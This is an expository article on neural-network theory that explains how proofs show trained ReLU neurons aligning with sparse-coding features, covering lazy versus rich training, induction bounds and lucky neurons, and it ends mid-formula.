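# Do trained neurons align with meaningful features, and how is alignment proved?

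## What it means for a neuron to align with a feature

An artificial neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on examples until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. The network's basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation that takes in a list of numbers and returns one number. If a neuron responded only to vertical edges, or only to the names of months, people could describe it in a few words. A network of such neurons would be far easier to understand than one whose neurons each respond to many unrelated things. Whether training produces such neurons is a question about directions in space, and part of it has a mathematical answer.

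Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, define a neuron by three operations. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, shifts the sum by a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The sum of products is the inner product of the weight vector w with the input x, written ⟨w, x⟩. The most popular nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which turns negative numbers into zero. In the convention of the alignment theorems, which subtract the bias b, the neuron computes

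output = ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ − b).

A positive b then works as a threshold: the output stays at zero until ⟨w, x⟩ exceeds it.

A neuron's weight vector w has as many entries as its input x, so both are vectors in the same space. Their inner product equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. Among inputs of equal length, the neuron therefore fires most strongly on the one that points in the same direction as w. To a first approximation, the direction of w determines what the neuron responds to.

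Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, which measures the error on the examples. Bandeira and colleagues derive that the gradient for a single neuron's weights w is the neuron's input multiplied by one number passed back from the later layers. That number includes the slope of the ReLU as a factor, which is zero whenever the input falls short of the threshold. Each step therefore adds to w some multiple of the inputs on which the neuron fired. After many steps, w is its random starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs (less any shrinkage from a penalty on large weights), so a pattern that recurs in those inputs can build up in w.

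### A model of the data

"Aligned with a feature" has no exact meaning until someone defines a feature. The theorems do so by assumption, with the sparse coding model:

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns M_1, M_2, … of the matrix M are the ground-truth features. The vector z gives the amount of each feature in the input. It is sparse, meaning almost all its entries are zero. The last term, ξ, is noise.

A grey-scale patch of four pixels can be written as a vector listing the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right pixels, with positive numbers for bright and negative for dark. A vertical edge is M_1 = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), a horizontal edge is M_2 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), and a diagonal pattern is M_3 = ½(1, −1, −1, 1). These vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. A patch with only the vertical edge has feature coefficients z = (1, 0, 0). Adding pixel noise ξ = (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.2) gives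 x = (0.6, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3). A neuron with weight vector M_1 has an inner product of 0.9 with x, made up of the true coefficient 1 and −0.1 of noise. A neuron with weight vector M_3 has an inner product of 0.2, all of it noise. If each neuron subtracts a bias of 0.5, the M_1 neuron returns 0.4 and the M_3 neuron returns 0 because its inner product is smaller than the bias.

The same effect is stronger in high dimensions. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) assumes d perpendicular features in a space of many more than d dimensions. Each entry of z is −1, 0 or 1 and is nonzero with probability of order (log log d)/d, so only a few features occur in any one input. The noise is Gaussian, with variance of order √(log d)/d in every coordinate. Suppose there are 1,000 features and a million coordinates, and set the unspecified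 constants to 1. The noise vector then has a length of about 51, while the signal's length is a little over 1. But the noise along any single feature is typically only 0.05, so a neuron that points along that feature picks up very little of it.

Neuroscientists first proposed sparse coding as a model of human vision, and the dictionaries they obtained from image patches resembled known features in part of the visual cortex. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses a version of the model with as many features as input dimensions, and checks it on AlexNet, an image classifier. Reconstructing photographs from the weight vectors of AlexNet's first layer took, on average, about 4 per cent of them or fewer. That network had been trained on images altered to fool it, and a first layer takes raw pixels as input, so the check doesn't show whether the model fits ordinary training or deeper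 layers. Wen and Li think real images require a hierarchical version of the model, which they do not analyse.

Within the model, any weight vector splits into parts:

w_i = Σ_j ⟨w_i, M_j⟩ M_j + Σ_j ⟨w_i, M_j^⊥⟩ M_j^⊥.

The first sum runs over the features, and the second over the remaining perpendicular directions, which contain only noise. In the four-pixel patch, the only such direction is uniform brightness, ½(1, 1, 1, 1). For example, the weight vector (0.9, −0.7, 0.5, −0.5) equals 1.3 M_1 + 0.1 M_2 + 0.3 M_3 plus 0.1 times the uniform brightness direction.

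The coefficient ⟨w_i, M_j⟩ is the correlation of the neuron with the feature. Dividing it by the length of w_i, which is 1.34 in the example, gives the cosine, which is 0.97 for the vertical edge. Unlike the correlation, which can rise just because the weight vector gets longer, the cosine rises only if the vector turns. The squared cosines over all directions add up to 1, so each one is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in that direction. In the example, the vertical edge accounts for 94 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li compare weight vectors by the absolute cosine, and give 0.2 as an example of a small value and 0.8 as an example of a large one. Even at 0.8, 36 per cent of the squared length lies in other directions.

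### How much alignment chance gives

An untrained neuron has some correlation with every feature, so showing alignment requires a correlation larger than chance would produce. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. In a random direction no coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d in d dimensions, as Bandeira and colleagues show. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the feature, the coordinate on that axis is the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the feature. The cosine's typical size is therefore 1/√d, which in 1,000 dimensions is about 0.03, an angle of 88 degrees.

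The more features a neuron is compared with, the better the best match will be by chance. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact density of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2) and concentrates around 90 degrees as d grows. In 1,000 dimensions, the largest of 1,000 such cosines is about 0.1, ignoring sign, so a neuron whose best match among 1,000 candidate features has a cosine of 0.1 is no better aligned than a random one. A layer of 1,000 random neurons has a million pairs of neuron and feature, and the best-aligned pair reaches about 0.16. These small chance alignments still matter to the theory because the proofs of alignment start from them.

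No cut-off carries over from one dimension to another. In the four-pixel patch the typical chance cosine is 0.5.

### Three claims under one name

People use "alignment" for three claims that need separate evidence. *Single-neuron alignment* means that a neuron's weight vector has a cosine near 1 with one feature and near 0 with the rest. *Subspace alignment* means that a layer's weight vectors together span the same space as the features and contain little noise. The weakest claim is that a *meaningful direction* exists, which means that some combination of neurons picks out a feature, even if no single neuron points along it.

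Two neurons in the patch can have perfect subspace alignment even though neither aligns with a single feature. Suppose their weight vectors are (M_1 + M_2)/√2 and (M_1 − M_2)/√2. These contain no noise and span exactly the plane of the vertical and horizontal edges, so subspace alignment is perfect. But each neuron has a cosine of 0.71, in absolute value, with both edges, so neither has a simple label. Adding the two weight vectors and dividing by √2 still recovers the vertical edge, M_1, but someone who inspects the neurons one by one would miss it.

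A single network can also satisfy the claims at different times. In the training method that Wen and Li analyse, a neuron's correlation with every feature at first grows by the same factor, so its weight vector turns towards the feature subspace but keeps its random mix of features. It comes to favour a few of them only later. The claims also have different chance levels. In d dimensions, a random vector has on average a share k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace, so with 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, about a tenth of an untrained weight vector's squared length already lies in the feature subspace.

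Nonlinear activation functions give us a reason to expect features to align with single neurons. If a layer were purely linear, we could rotate all its weight vectors together and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the function the network computes. The directions of individual neurons would then be arbitrary. A ReLU acts on each neuron's sum separately, so the same rotation would change the function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the neurons a "privileged basis" for this reason, but acknowledge that concepts need not align with it.

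So far "weight vector" has meant the input weights, which determine what makes a neuron fire. A neuron also has output weights, which determine what it adds to the rest of the network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, both vectors lie in the same space because the neuron reads from and adds to the same running sum (the residual stream). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the cosine between the two vectors in 12 language models. A cosine near 1 means that the neuron strengthens the direction it responds to, and a cosine near −1 means that it removes that direction. The median cosine was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones. A label that correctly describes what a neuron responds to may therefore be wrong about its effect.

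Alignment is even harder to define for the neurons in those 12 models because they are gated. Each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of their inner products with the input, one of which first passes through a smooth relative of the ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two input vectors are nearly perpendicular yet seem to stand for the same concept. Such a neuron has two cosines with the feature, and the theorems do not directly apply to it because they assume a single input vector per neuron.

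### Training in which nothing can align

In one well-studied kind of training, the weights barely move from their random starting values. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and attribute it to scale. If a large factor α multiplies the network's output, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a great deal, so the network can fit its examples while the weights move only a distance that shrinks like 1/α. Over so short a distance, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, and training amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of random functions. Very wide networks do the same under a standard choice of scaling. A fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), then governs training, so lazy training is also called the NTK regime. Such a network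 can reach zero training error because many neurons each shift slightly, but a neuron whose cosine with a feature starts at 0.03 ends with about the same cosine. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore object that in NTK analyses the features "stay at random initialization", and they wrote their theorems to get beyond this regime, as did Wen and Li.

Experiments suggest that neurons align with features better when networks train outside the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues generated data from a network with three neurons and trained a second ReLU network on them. With small starting weights, the second network learned the directions of the first network's three neurons. With large starting weights, it missed those directions and did worse on new data, even though its training error was nearly zero. Image classifiers also lost accuracy when the researchers pushed them into the lazy regime. Tong and Pehlevan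 (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, saw the contrast in the weights of a network trained to judge whether the two halves of an input were the same. Outside the lazy regime, the two halves of each weight vector became nearly parallel or nearly opposite, which matches the structure of the task. In lazy training, they stayed far from either arrangement.

The lazy and rich regimes are the ends of a scale. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives that in wide networks a single quantity, the "richness" of training, sets how far the hidden layers move. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also stresses that infinite width does not force a network to be lazy. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, say that practical networks often operate far from the lazy end. *Revisiting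 the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) is the one exception, defining a sense in which features do evolve in lazy training. But it notes that with one hidden layer, the learned representation stays random and fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li study this one-hidden-layer case, as do Wen and Li.

Researchers disagree about how training changes the weights. One view is that it turns single neurons towards single features, so that each weight vector consists mostly of one M_j, or a few. Another is that training finds only the subspace that the features share, and a neuron's position within it has no particular meaning. A third is that neurons mix features, often because a network stores more features than it has neurons (superposition), so researchers must recover the meaningful directions by other means.

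## The view that single neurons align with single features, and how it is proved

In the strongest form of the view that single neurons align with single features, ordinary gradient descent from a random start turns at least one neuron towards each feature M_j until the cosine between them is close to 1, without being given the features. The random starting weights determine which neuron aligns with which feature. The network needs only slightly more neurons than features, and the numbers of examples and training steps are at most polynomial in d, the number of features.

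Wen and Li prove a claim of this kind for d features and d^1.01 neurons. After training, every feature has at least one neuron in which it is the only large component. The squares of that neuron's other components add up to a vanishing share of its squared length as d grows, so the cosine between the neuron and the feature tends to 1. Other neurons may end up with several features, but the number stays below a constant that does not grow with d.

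With random initialization, such a process starts from a small lead. With 1,000 features, a neuron's largest starting correlation is on average only about a tenth larger than its second largest. A proof has to show how training makes the largest correlation dominate almost completely, and why the other 999 correlations and the noise do not grow to match it.

### How a small lead grows

Take a neuron whose correlations with two features start at c_1 = 1.1 and c_2 = 1.0. If these are its only components, its cosine with the first feature is 0.74. Suppose each correlation grows at a rate that depends only on its own size. Three growth rules give very different results at time t = 0.9:

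| Growth rule | c_1 | c_2 | Ratio | Cosine with feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: dc/dt = c | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| Quadratic: dc/dt = c² | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.996 |
| Threshold: dc/dt = c if c > 1.05, otherwise 0 | 2.71 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.94 |

Linear growth multiplies both correlations by the same factor, e^t, so their ratio stays at 1.1 and the neuron's weight vector gets longer without changing direction. Under quadratic growth, the solution is c(t) = c(0)/(1 − c(0)t), and the ratio of the larger correlation to the smaller grows without bound. Under the threshold rule, only the first correlation grows.

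We can write the general condition in one line. If a correlation grows at rate g(c), then

d/dt log(c_1/c_2) = g(c_1)/c_1 − g(c_2)/c_2.

The lead widens only if growth per unit of correlation, g(c)/c, is higher for the larger correlation. If growth is linear, g(c)/c is the same for both correlations, so the right-hand side is zero.

Under linear growth, one correlation can outgrow the other if the features have different rates, but the same feature then dominates in every neuron. If c_2 grew at rate 1.2c_2 because the second feature was more common, it would eventually overtake c_1 in every neuron, whatever the starting weights. Different neurons can align with different features only if the growth rule has a nonlinearity or a threshold.

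Linear growth also explains why neurons keep their random mix of features in the first stage of Wen and Li's training, even though the network uses ReLUs. To simplify the mathematics, they pair each ReLU with its mirror image, so that a neuron returns ReLU(u − b) − ReLU(−u − b), where u = ⟨w, x⟩. When b = 0, this expression equals u, so the neuron is linear. Once b is positive, the neuron returns zero whenever u lies between −b and b, and separation can begin. Wen and Li raise b by hand on a set schedule, as do Allen-Zhu and Li, so in both theorems the researchers supply the ingredient that separates the features.

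In *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020), the separation comes from faster-than-linear growth instead. In the stage where some neurons outgrow the rest, the fourth-order part of the loss dominates the gradient, and the proof relates training to the tensor power method. For perpendicular features and a fourth-order tensor, this method cubes the vector's correlation with each feature, rescales the vector and repeats. A ratio of 1.1 between two correlations becomes 1.33, then 2.36, then 13, then more than 2,000. By the end of the stage, a small fraction of the neurons are much longer than a typical one.

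### The steps of a proof

A proof of alignment begins by replacing the update of one long weight vector with separate updates of single numbers. Taking the inner product of the gradient step with M_j gives a rule for the correlation c_j = ⟨w, M_j⟩ alone. In the supervised setting of Allen-Zhu and Li, where every input has a label y of 1 or −1, the rule is, up to constant factors,

c_j(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) c_j(t) + η E[y · F(x) · (z_j + ⟨ξ, M_j⟩)] ± a small error.

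Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and E is the average over inputs. F(x) is 1 if the neuron fires on x and 0 otherwise. The features are perpendicular, so the other features drop out of the last bracket. They can affect c_j only through F(x), by helping to push the neuron over its threshold.

The growth of the neuron's weights along M_j therefore depends on whether c_j exceeds the threshold b. If c_j is above b, the feature alone can make the neuron fire, so the neuron fires on nearly every input that contains the feature at full strength with the right sign. Each such input adds a little more of M_j to the weights. At least a fraction of order 1/d of inputs contain the feature at full strength, and the average growth per step is of order η/d. If c_j is clearly below b, the neuron fires on the feature only when the rest of the input raises the inner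 product enough. Let Γ be the probability that the rest of the input pushes the inner product past a small fixed fraction of b. Allen-Zhu and Li show that growth is then at most of order ηΓ(log d)/d, and that Γ tends to zero as d grows.

The second step sorts the neurons by their random starting weights, because much depends on which correlations start above the threshold. Each starting correlation is a Gaussian random number, and the largest of d such numbers is typically about √(2 log d) standard deviations. A winning neuron has one correlation slightly above that level and all the others slightly below it. Some neurons are too close to that level to classify, so Allen-Zhu and Li, like Wen and Li, define a strict set of sure winners for each feature and a looser set of possible ones. They prove lower bounds for the strict set and upper bounds for neurons outside the looser set, without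 needing to determine which neurons in between are winners.

*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) sorts the neurons one step later, by their gradient rather than their starting weights. The winning neurons are those whose gradient comes close to a weight vector of the network that defines the correct answers. Such neurons may not exist at the start but appear after the first gradient step. The paper uses this to explain the lottery ticket hypothesis for two-layer networks. The hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a smaller network that, trained alone, does about as well in about as many steps. But the analysis covers only early steps and leaves open whether features keep developing later.

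The third step is to write down the induction hypothesis, the list of bounds that will hold throughout a stage of training. Wen and Li's list for their second stage is a good example. In the table, ε is a small positive constant, d_1 is the number of input dimensions, and "about" means up to powers of log d.

| Quantity | Bound at every step of the stage |
|---|---|
| Aligned correlation of a winning neuron | at least (1 + ε)b |
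| Each misaligned correlation with a feature | at most (1 − ε)b, and at most about ‖w‖/√d |
| Number of features with squared correlation above b²/√(log d) | at most of order d/2^√(log d) |
| Correlation with each noise direction | at most about ‖w‖/√d_1 |
| Length of the weight vector | ‖w‖² at most d·b²/log d |

The aligned bound ensures that the feature can make the neuron fire, and the misaligned bound ensures that no other feature can do so alone. The limit on the number of moderately large correlations guards against several features crossing the threshold together. With 1,000 features and the unspecified constant set to 1, at most about 160 features could have a correlation above 0.62b.

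At the noise level in this data model, the noise term ⟨w, ξ⟩ has variance of order ‖w‖²√(log d)/d. The bound on ‖w‖² keeps this to at most b²/√(log d), which shrinks slowly relative to b² as d grows.

The induction step shows that if every bound holds at step t, every bound also holds at step t+1. Allen-Zhu and Li split this step into four lemmas. The first gives a lower bound on the growth of aligned correlations, the second an upper bound on the growth of any correlation, the third a much smaller upper bound for misaligned ones, and the fourth a bound on the effect of noise. The first three explicitly assume the step-t bounds on the neurons. Substituting the lemmas into the rule for c_j shows that both gaps remain after the step. In their proof, the threshold rises by a fixed amount per step. An aligned correlation that is still near the threshold gains at least about 20 times that amount,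 while a misaligned one gains far less than that amount.

In a made-up example, the threshold starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 per step. The aligned correlation starts at 1.1 and gains 0.2 per step, while a misaligned one starts at 0.9 and gains 0.001 per step. After 100 steps, the threshold is 2, the aligned correlation is 21.1 and the misaligned one is 1.0. The misaligned correlation has grown slightly but fallen from 90 per cent of the threshold to 50 per cent.

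The induction has to stop at a chosen time because its estimates hold only over a limited range. In the quadratic race above, c_1 would become infinite at t = 10/11. In a real network, growth slows as the loss falls, and the growth rule changes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's first phase, the weights are so small that the network's output is close to zero for every input. The slope of the loss is then almost exactly ½ everywhere, and no neuron affects the training of another. (Some proofs for clustered data rely on neurons staying decoupled in this way.) The phase ends after a number of steps of order d²σ_0/(kη), where σ_0 is the size of the starting weights and k is the typical number of features in an input. By then the neurons have begun to specialise, but the network still classifies no better than chance.

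Each stage then starts from what the previous one established. By the end of their first phase, Allen-Zhu and Li have much tighter bounds on the misaligned correlations than at the start. They need these bounds in the second phase because the slope of the loss now varies from input to input and they have to prove the growth lemmas again. In Wen and Li's proof, the linear first stage ends with at least half of every neuron's squared length in the feature directions. They then set the threshold to √(2 log d/d) times the neuron's length. This value falls in the narrow gap between the winners' aligned correlations and the misaligned ones, so the first two rows of the table hold as soon as the second stage begins.

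### Why the bounds depend on each other

Many small correlations can add up to a large vector. Suppose a neuron has an aligned correlation of 1 and 1,000 misaligned correlations of 0.05 each. The misaligned part has length 0.05 × √1,000 = 1.58, so it is longer than the aligned part, and the neuron's cosine with its own feature is 0.53. An input of length 1 along the misaligned part has an inner product of 1.58 with the neuron, so it activates the neuron more strongly than the feature itself does.

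Bounding each misaligned correlation separately is therefore not enough, unless the bound is far below 1/√d of the aligned correlation. The proof also needs to bound their combined effect, which is why there are rows on length and on the number of moderately large correlations. Sparsity also helps, because an input with five active features, each with a coefficient of at most 1, involves only five of the 1,000 small correlations, and these contribute at most 0.25.

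The lower bound on aligned growth depends on this combined effect. Allen-Zhu and Li show that an aligned neuron's inner product exceeds the threshold with probability at least 1 − 2Γ when z_j = 1, and at most 2Γ when z_j = −1. If Γ is 0.01, these bounds are 98 and 2 per cent, so firing is a strong sign that the feature is present and the gradient points along M_j. If Γ is 0.25, both bounds are 50 per cent, so the neuron might fire equally often in both cases, and the lemma no longer guarantees that the aligned correlation grows. Γ is small only because the misaligned part of the weight vector is small.

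The upper bounds also depend on the lower bound. Misaligned correlations stay harmless because the threshold rises faster than they do, but the threshold can keep rising without silencing the neuron only if the aligned correlation stays above it. If the aligned correlation gained only 0.005 per step in the made-up example, the threshold would reach it after 20 steps, and the feature alone could no longer make the neuron fire.

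The result needs both kinds of bound. Without the upper bounds, a correlation of 0.9 might rise above the threshold and then grow as fast as the aligned one, leaving the neuron with two features. The theorem would still be true without the lower bound, but it wouldn't show that the neuron aligns with any feature, since a weight vector of zeros satisfies every upper bound in the table.

The proof avoids circularity, despite this mutual dependence, by deriving the bounds at each step only from the bounds at the previous step. Let A_t be the statement that the lower bound on the aligned correlation holds at step t, and B_t the statement that the upper bounds on the misaligned correlations hold at step t. The properties of the random start give A_0 and B_0. A_t and B_t together then imply both A_{t+1} and B_{t+1}.

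The same ordering explains why researchers prove the bounds together. An induction on A alone would fail at the first step that needed B, and vice versa. Each statement added to the induction hypothesis can be assumed at step t but must also be proved at step t+1. Much of the length of these papers comes from finding a list of statements strong enough that, if they all hold at step t, they all hold at step t+1.

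### From averages to a real training run

The growth rule uses the population gradient, which is averaged over all possible inputs. This average simplifies the calculation because the feature coefficients are independent and average to zero, so products such as z_j z_k average to zero whenever j and k differ. Real training uses the sample gradient, which is averaged over a finite set of examples, so every proof of this type has to show that the two gradients are close.

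Concentration inequalities do this by bounding the probability that an average of many independent terms is far from its expected value. Suppose a feature occurs in one input out of 1,000. A batch of 1,000 inputs has a 37 per cent chance of not including the feature, so the sample gradient would often contain no information about it. A batch of a million includes it about 1,000 times, with a typical deviation of 32, or 3 per cent. Errors also accumulate over the steps, so the error in each step must be small enough that the total stays well below the gap between aligned and misaligned correlations. Both papers therefore let the number of examples be a large, unspecified power of d.

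The proof depends on whether each step uses new examples. Wen and Li draw a fresh batch every time, so the current weights are independent of the batch and an ordinary concentration inequality applies. Allen-Zhu and Li reuse one training set throughout. The weights then depend on the examples that produce the next gradient, so the terms in that gradient are not independent given the weights. They therefore show that the sample and population gradients are close for all weights of bounded size at once. They prove this on a fine grid of weights, then use the smoothness of the averaged gradient to cover the points in between.

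The proofs combine many such guarantees with the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several bad events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events do not have to be independent, which is essential because each training step depends on the one before.

The union bound also shows why the layer needs spare neurons. With 1,000 features, the level √(2 log d) is 3.72 standard deviations. A given neuron's starting correlation with a given feature exceeds that level, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.0002. In a layer of 50,000 neurons, the probability that no neuron exceeds it for a given feature is about 0.00005, so the probability that at least one of the 1,000 features lacks such a neuron is at most about 5 per cent. With 100,000 neurons, it is at most about two in a million.

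Wen and Li's theorem holds once d is large enough, but it doesn't specify how large. For d = 1,000, its d^1.01 neurons would number only 1,072, and about four features in five would have no neuron above the level. The theorem describes how the required number of neurons scales with d, so it can't be used to work out how wide a real layer should be.

Wen and Li define "with high probability" as a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Ω(log² d)), where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". As d grows, the chance of failure eventually falls below every fixed power of 1/d. A proof can therefore use a union bound, which adds up the chances of failure over every neuron, feature and training step, and still get a negligible total. With d = 1,000 and the constant set to 1, one event fails with a probability of about 2 × 10^−21. The probability that any of a trillion such events fails, enough for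 a million pairs of neuron and feature over a million steps, is at most two in a billion. The random start happens only once, so a weaker guarantee is enough for it. Allen-Zhu and Li show that its required properties fail with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/d³.

### The earlier proofs began near the answer

The approach builds on work on sparse coding. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) sought to explain why simple methods recover the features M from data so well in practice. Their algorithm resembles a layer of neurons, although it does not train a classifier. It keeps one estimated vector w_i for each feature. For every input, it computes the inner products ⟨w_i, x⟩ and sets those below a fixed threshold to zero, which gives an estimate of the coefficients z. It then adjusts each active w_i using the difference between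 the input and its reconstruction from these estimates.

Their theorem requires a warm start, in which every estimate already lies close to its true feature. The permitted distance is a small constant times 1/log n, where n is the number of input dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, with the constant set to 1, the permitted distance between unit vectors is 0.14, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.99. A separate algorithm supplies this start. From there, thresholding recovers the correct set of active features and their signs for almost every input. The average update then points almost exactly from the estimate w_i towards the true feature M_i, and the expected squared distance between them shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a small floor.

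Like the later proofs, this one maintains two statements together. Arora and colleagues show by induction that each estimate is close to its own feature and that the matrix of all the errors has a bounded norm (the most by which it can stretch a vector of length 1). The first statement does not imply the second, because small errors can add up, just as small misaligned correlations do. If 1,000 estimates are each off by 0.1 in the same direction, the error matrix has a norm of 3.2. For perpendicular features, the induction requires a norm of at most 2, which is twice the norm of the matrix M.

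They first prove the theorem as if each step had infinitely many examples, then prove it again with a finite number of fresh ones. The finite version has a higher error floor, of order √(k/n) instead of k/n, where k is the number of active features and n is the number of dimensions. With 9 active features in 10,000 dimensions, and the constants set to 1, the floor rises from 0.0009 to 0.03.

This older theorem is more general than those of Wen and Li and Allen-Zhu and Li in that it allows more features than input dimensions, provided the features overlap only slightly. The main proofs in the two later papers use perpendicular features. But the warm start removes the hardest part of the problem. Each estimate begins close to its own feature, so the proof doesn't have to show how one feature comes to dominate a neuron or which neurons end up aligned. A theorem about neurons that start at a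 cosine of 0.99 gives no reason to think that a randomly initialised neuron, which starts at about 0.1 at best, will reach that level. Allen-Zhu and Li name the warm start as the main difference between such results and their own, which begins from random weights.

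## Supervised training gives each neuron one main feature and a trace of the others

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training a two-layer ReLU classifier gives every feature at least one neuron of its own. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people may not notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In their explanation, a trained neuron points almost exactly along one feature but also contains a little of every other feature, and attackers can exploit these traces.

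### The task and the network

The inputs follow the sparse coding model, with d perpendicular features in d dimensions. Each input contains about k features, where k is less than √d. In the main theorems, k = d^0.36, or about 28 when d = 10,000. Each coefficient z_j is either zero or has a random sign and a size between 1/√k and 1. The signal Mz has a length of about 1, and the noise may be longer by any constant factor.

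The label is y = sign(⟨w⋆, z⟩), where w⋆ is a fixed list of numbers, one per feature. It is part of the task, not a neuron's weights. Its entries all have roughly the same size, so every feature affects the label about equally.

A linear classifier could try to compute the label from ⟨Mw⋆, x⟩, but this sum also collects noise from all d directions. Even without noise, a perturbation with length of order 1/√d flips its answer. A better classifier would measure each ⟨M_j, x⟩ separately and set values smaller than about half of 1/√k to zero. It withstands perturbations of length up to nearly 1/√k, which is about 0.19 in the example, and no classifier can do much better. A layer with one neuron per feature and a suitable threshold could implement this classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li ask whether gradient descent finds such a layer.

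Their network has m = d^(1+c_0) neurons, where c_0 is a small positive constant, and computes

f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ − b + ρ_i) − ReLU(−⟨w_i, x⟩ − b + ρ_i)].

The ρ_i are small random numbers that smooth the ReLU and simplify the proof. The output weights stay at 1, so training changes only the w_i. The shared threshold b rises on a schedule until it is slightly below 1/√k and then stays there. The objective is the logistic loss plus a penalty on long weight vectors.

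### Lucky neurons

Let σ_0 be the standard deviation of the starting correlations. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance that one of them exceeds √(c log d) standard deviations in size is d^(−c/2). In their informal statement, Allen-Zhu and Li separate the possible winners from the sure ones with two levels just above c = 2:

- A neuron is *potentially lucky* for feature j if ⟨M_j, w_i⟩² is at least 2.01 σ_0² log d.
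- It is *surely lucky* for feature j if ⟨M_j, w_i⟩² is at least 2.02 σ_0² log d and its squared correlation with every other feature is at most 2.01 σ_0² log d.

At d = 10,000 these levels are 4.30 and 4.31 standard deviations. The formal definition of a surely lucky neuron also requires the correlation to have the same sign as w⋆_j. If the signs differ, the neuron pushes the output towards the wrong label when the feature occurs, and training shrinks the correlation.

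In the formal version, the levels depend on the width of the network. They are 2 + 2c_0 − 3γc_0 and 2 + 2c_0 − γc_0, where γ is another small constant. The expected number of neurons above the upper level for a given feature is then about

d^(1+c_0) × d^(−(1 + c_0 − γc_0/2)) = d^(γc_0/2),

which grows with d, though extremely slowly. The same calculation gives d^(3γc_0/2) neurons above the lower level. With high probability, every feature therefore has at least one surely lucky neuron and only a few potentially lucky ones, and no neuron is potentially lucky for more than a constant number of features.

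These counts also imply that most neurons in a very large network are not lucky for any feature. At most about d^(1+2γc_0) of the d^(1+c_0) neurons are potentially lucky, and this share tends to zero as d grows. The theorem does not guarantee that every neuron has a main feature, even though it guarantees at least one neuron for each feature.

### How the lead widens and then holds

In the first phase, the induction on the gaps around the rising threshold b shows that every surely lucky neuron stays surely lucky, and that no neuron becomes potentially lucky for a feature if it wasn't at the start.

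The induction hypothesis also includes bounds on all neurons, both lucky and unlucky, and these bounds tighten twice during the phase. In the table, σ_w is a scale that starts at σ_0 and rises in proportion to b, and "about" means up to logarithms and very small powers of d.

| Point in the first phase | Squared length of w_i | Correlations, for all but a constant number of features | Chance that the rest of the input brings the neuron near its threshold |
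|---|---|---|---|
| Start | at most 2dσ_w² | below b by a fixed fraction | e^(−Ω(log^(1/4) d)) |
| After about dσ_0/η steps | at most dσ_w²/log² d | below σ_w/log d | of order k/d |
| End, after about d²σ_0/(kη) steps | at most about kσ_w² | below about b·k^1.5/d | of order k/d |

At the start, a neuron's squared length is spread over all d features. The scale then rises while the misaligned correlations hardly grow, so they become negligible relative to the scale and the neuron becomes much more selective. With d = 10,000 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the chance in the last column falls from 17 per cent to 0.3 per cent. By then, the rest of the input can bring a neuron near its threshold only if it contains one of the few other features that still correlate sizeably with the neuron. Each of these occurs with probability of order k/d.

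Allen-Zhu and Li show that in the second phase, a lucky neuron keeps its feature for d^(O(log d))/η steps, which is more than any polynomial in d. It does so even though, as the loss falls, it might stop growing or even shrink because other neurons already account for its feature.

The argument starts from the weakest occurrence of a feature, which has a coefficient of 1/√k. A lucky neuron's aligned correlation grows until it exceeds 2√k·b, so even the weakest occurrence contributes more than 2b to the inner product. The neuron or its mirror image then fires on almost every input that contains the feature. All neurons above this level for the same feature fire on almost the same inputs, so they receive almost the same update along M_j. Their updates differ mainly because the penalty shrinks long vectors faster than short ones. A lucky neuron's correlation therefore never falls below a fixed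 fraction of the largest correlation that any neuron has with that feature.

This also puts a lower bound on the correlation. If a lucky neuron's correlation with the feature fell towards 2√k·b, every other neuron's correlation with it would also have to be small. The network's output would then barely depend on the feature, so using the feature more would lower the loss, and the next updates would increase the correlation again.

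The misaligned correlations stop growing when the penalty removes as much as the updates add. An update adds at most about ηk/d² to a misaligned correlation c, because the neuron responds to the rest of the input with a probability of order k/d. The penalty removes about ηc/d, which equals ηk/d² when c is about k/d.

### What a trained neuron contains

The result is a formula for every neuron at the end of training:

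w_i = Σ_{j in N_i} α_ij w⋆_j M_j + Σ_{j not in N_i} β_ij w⋆_j M_j.

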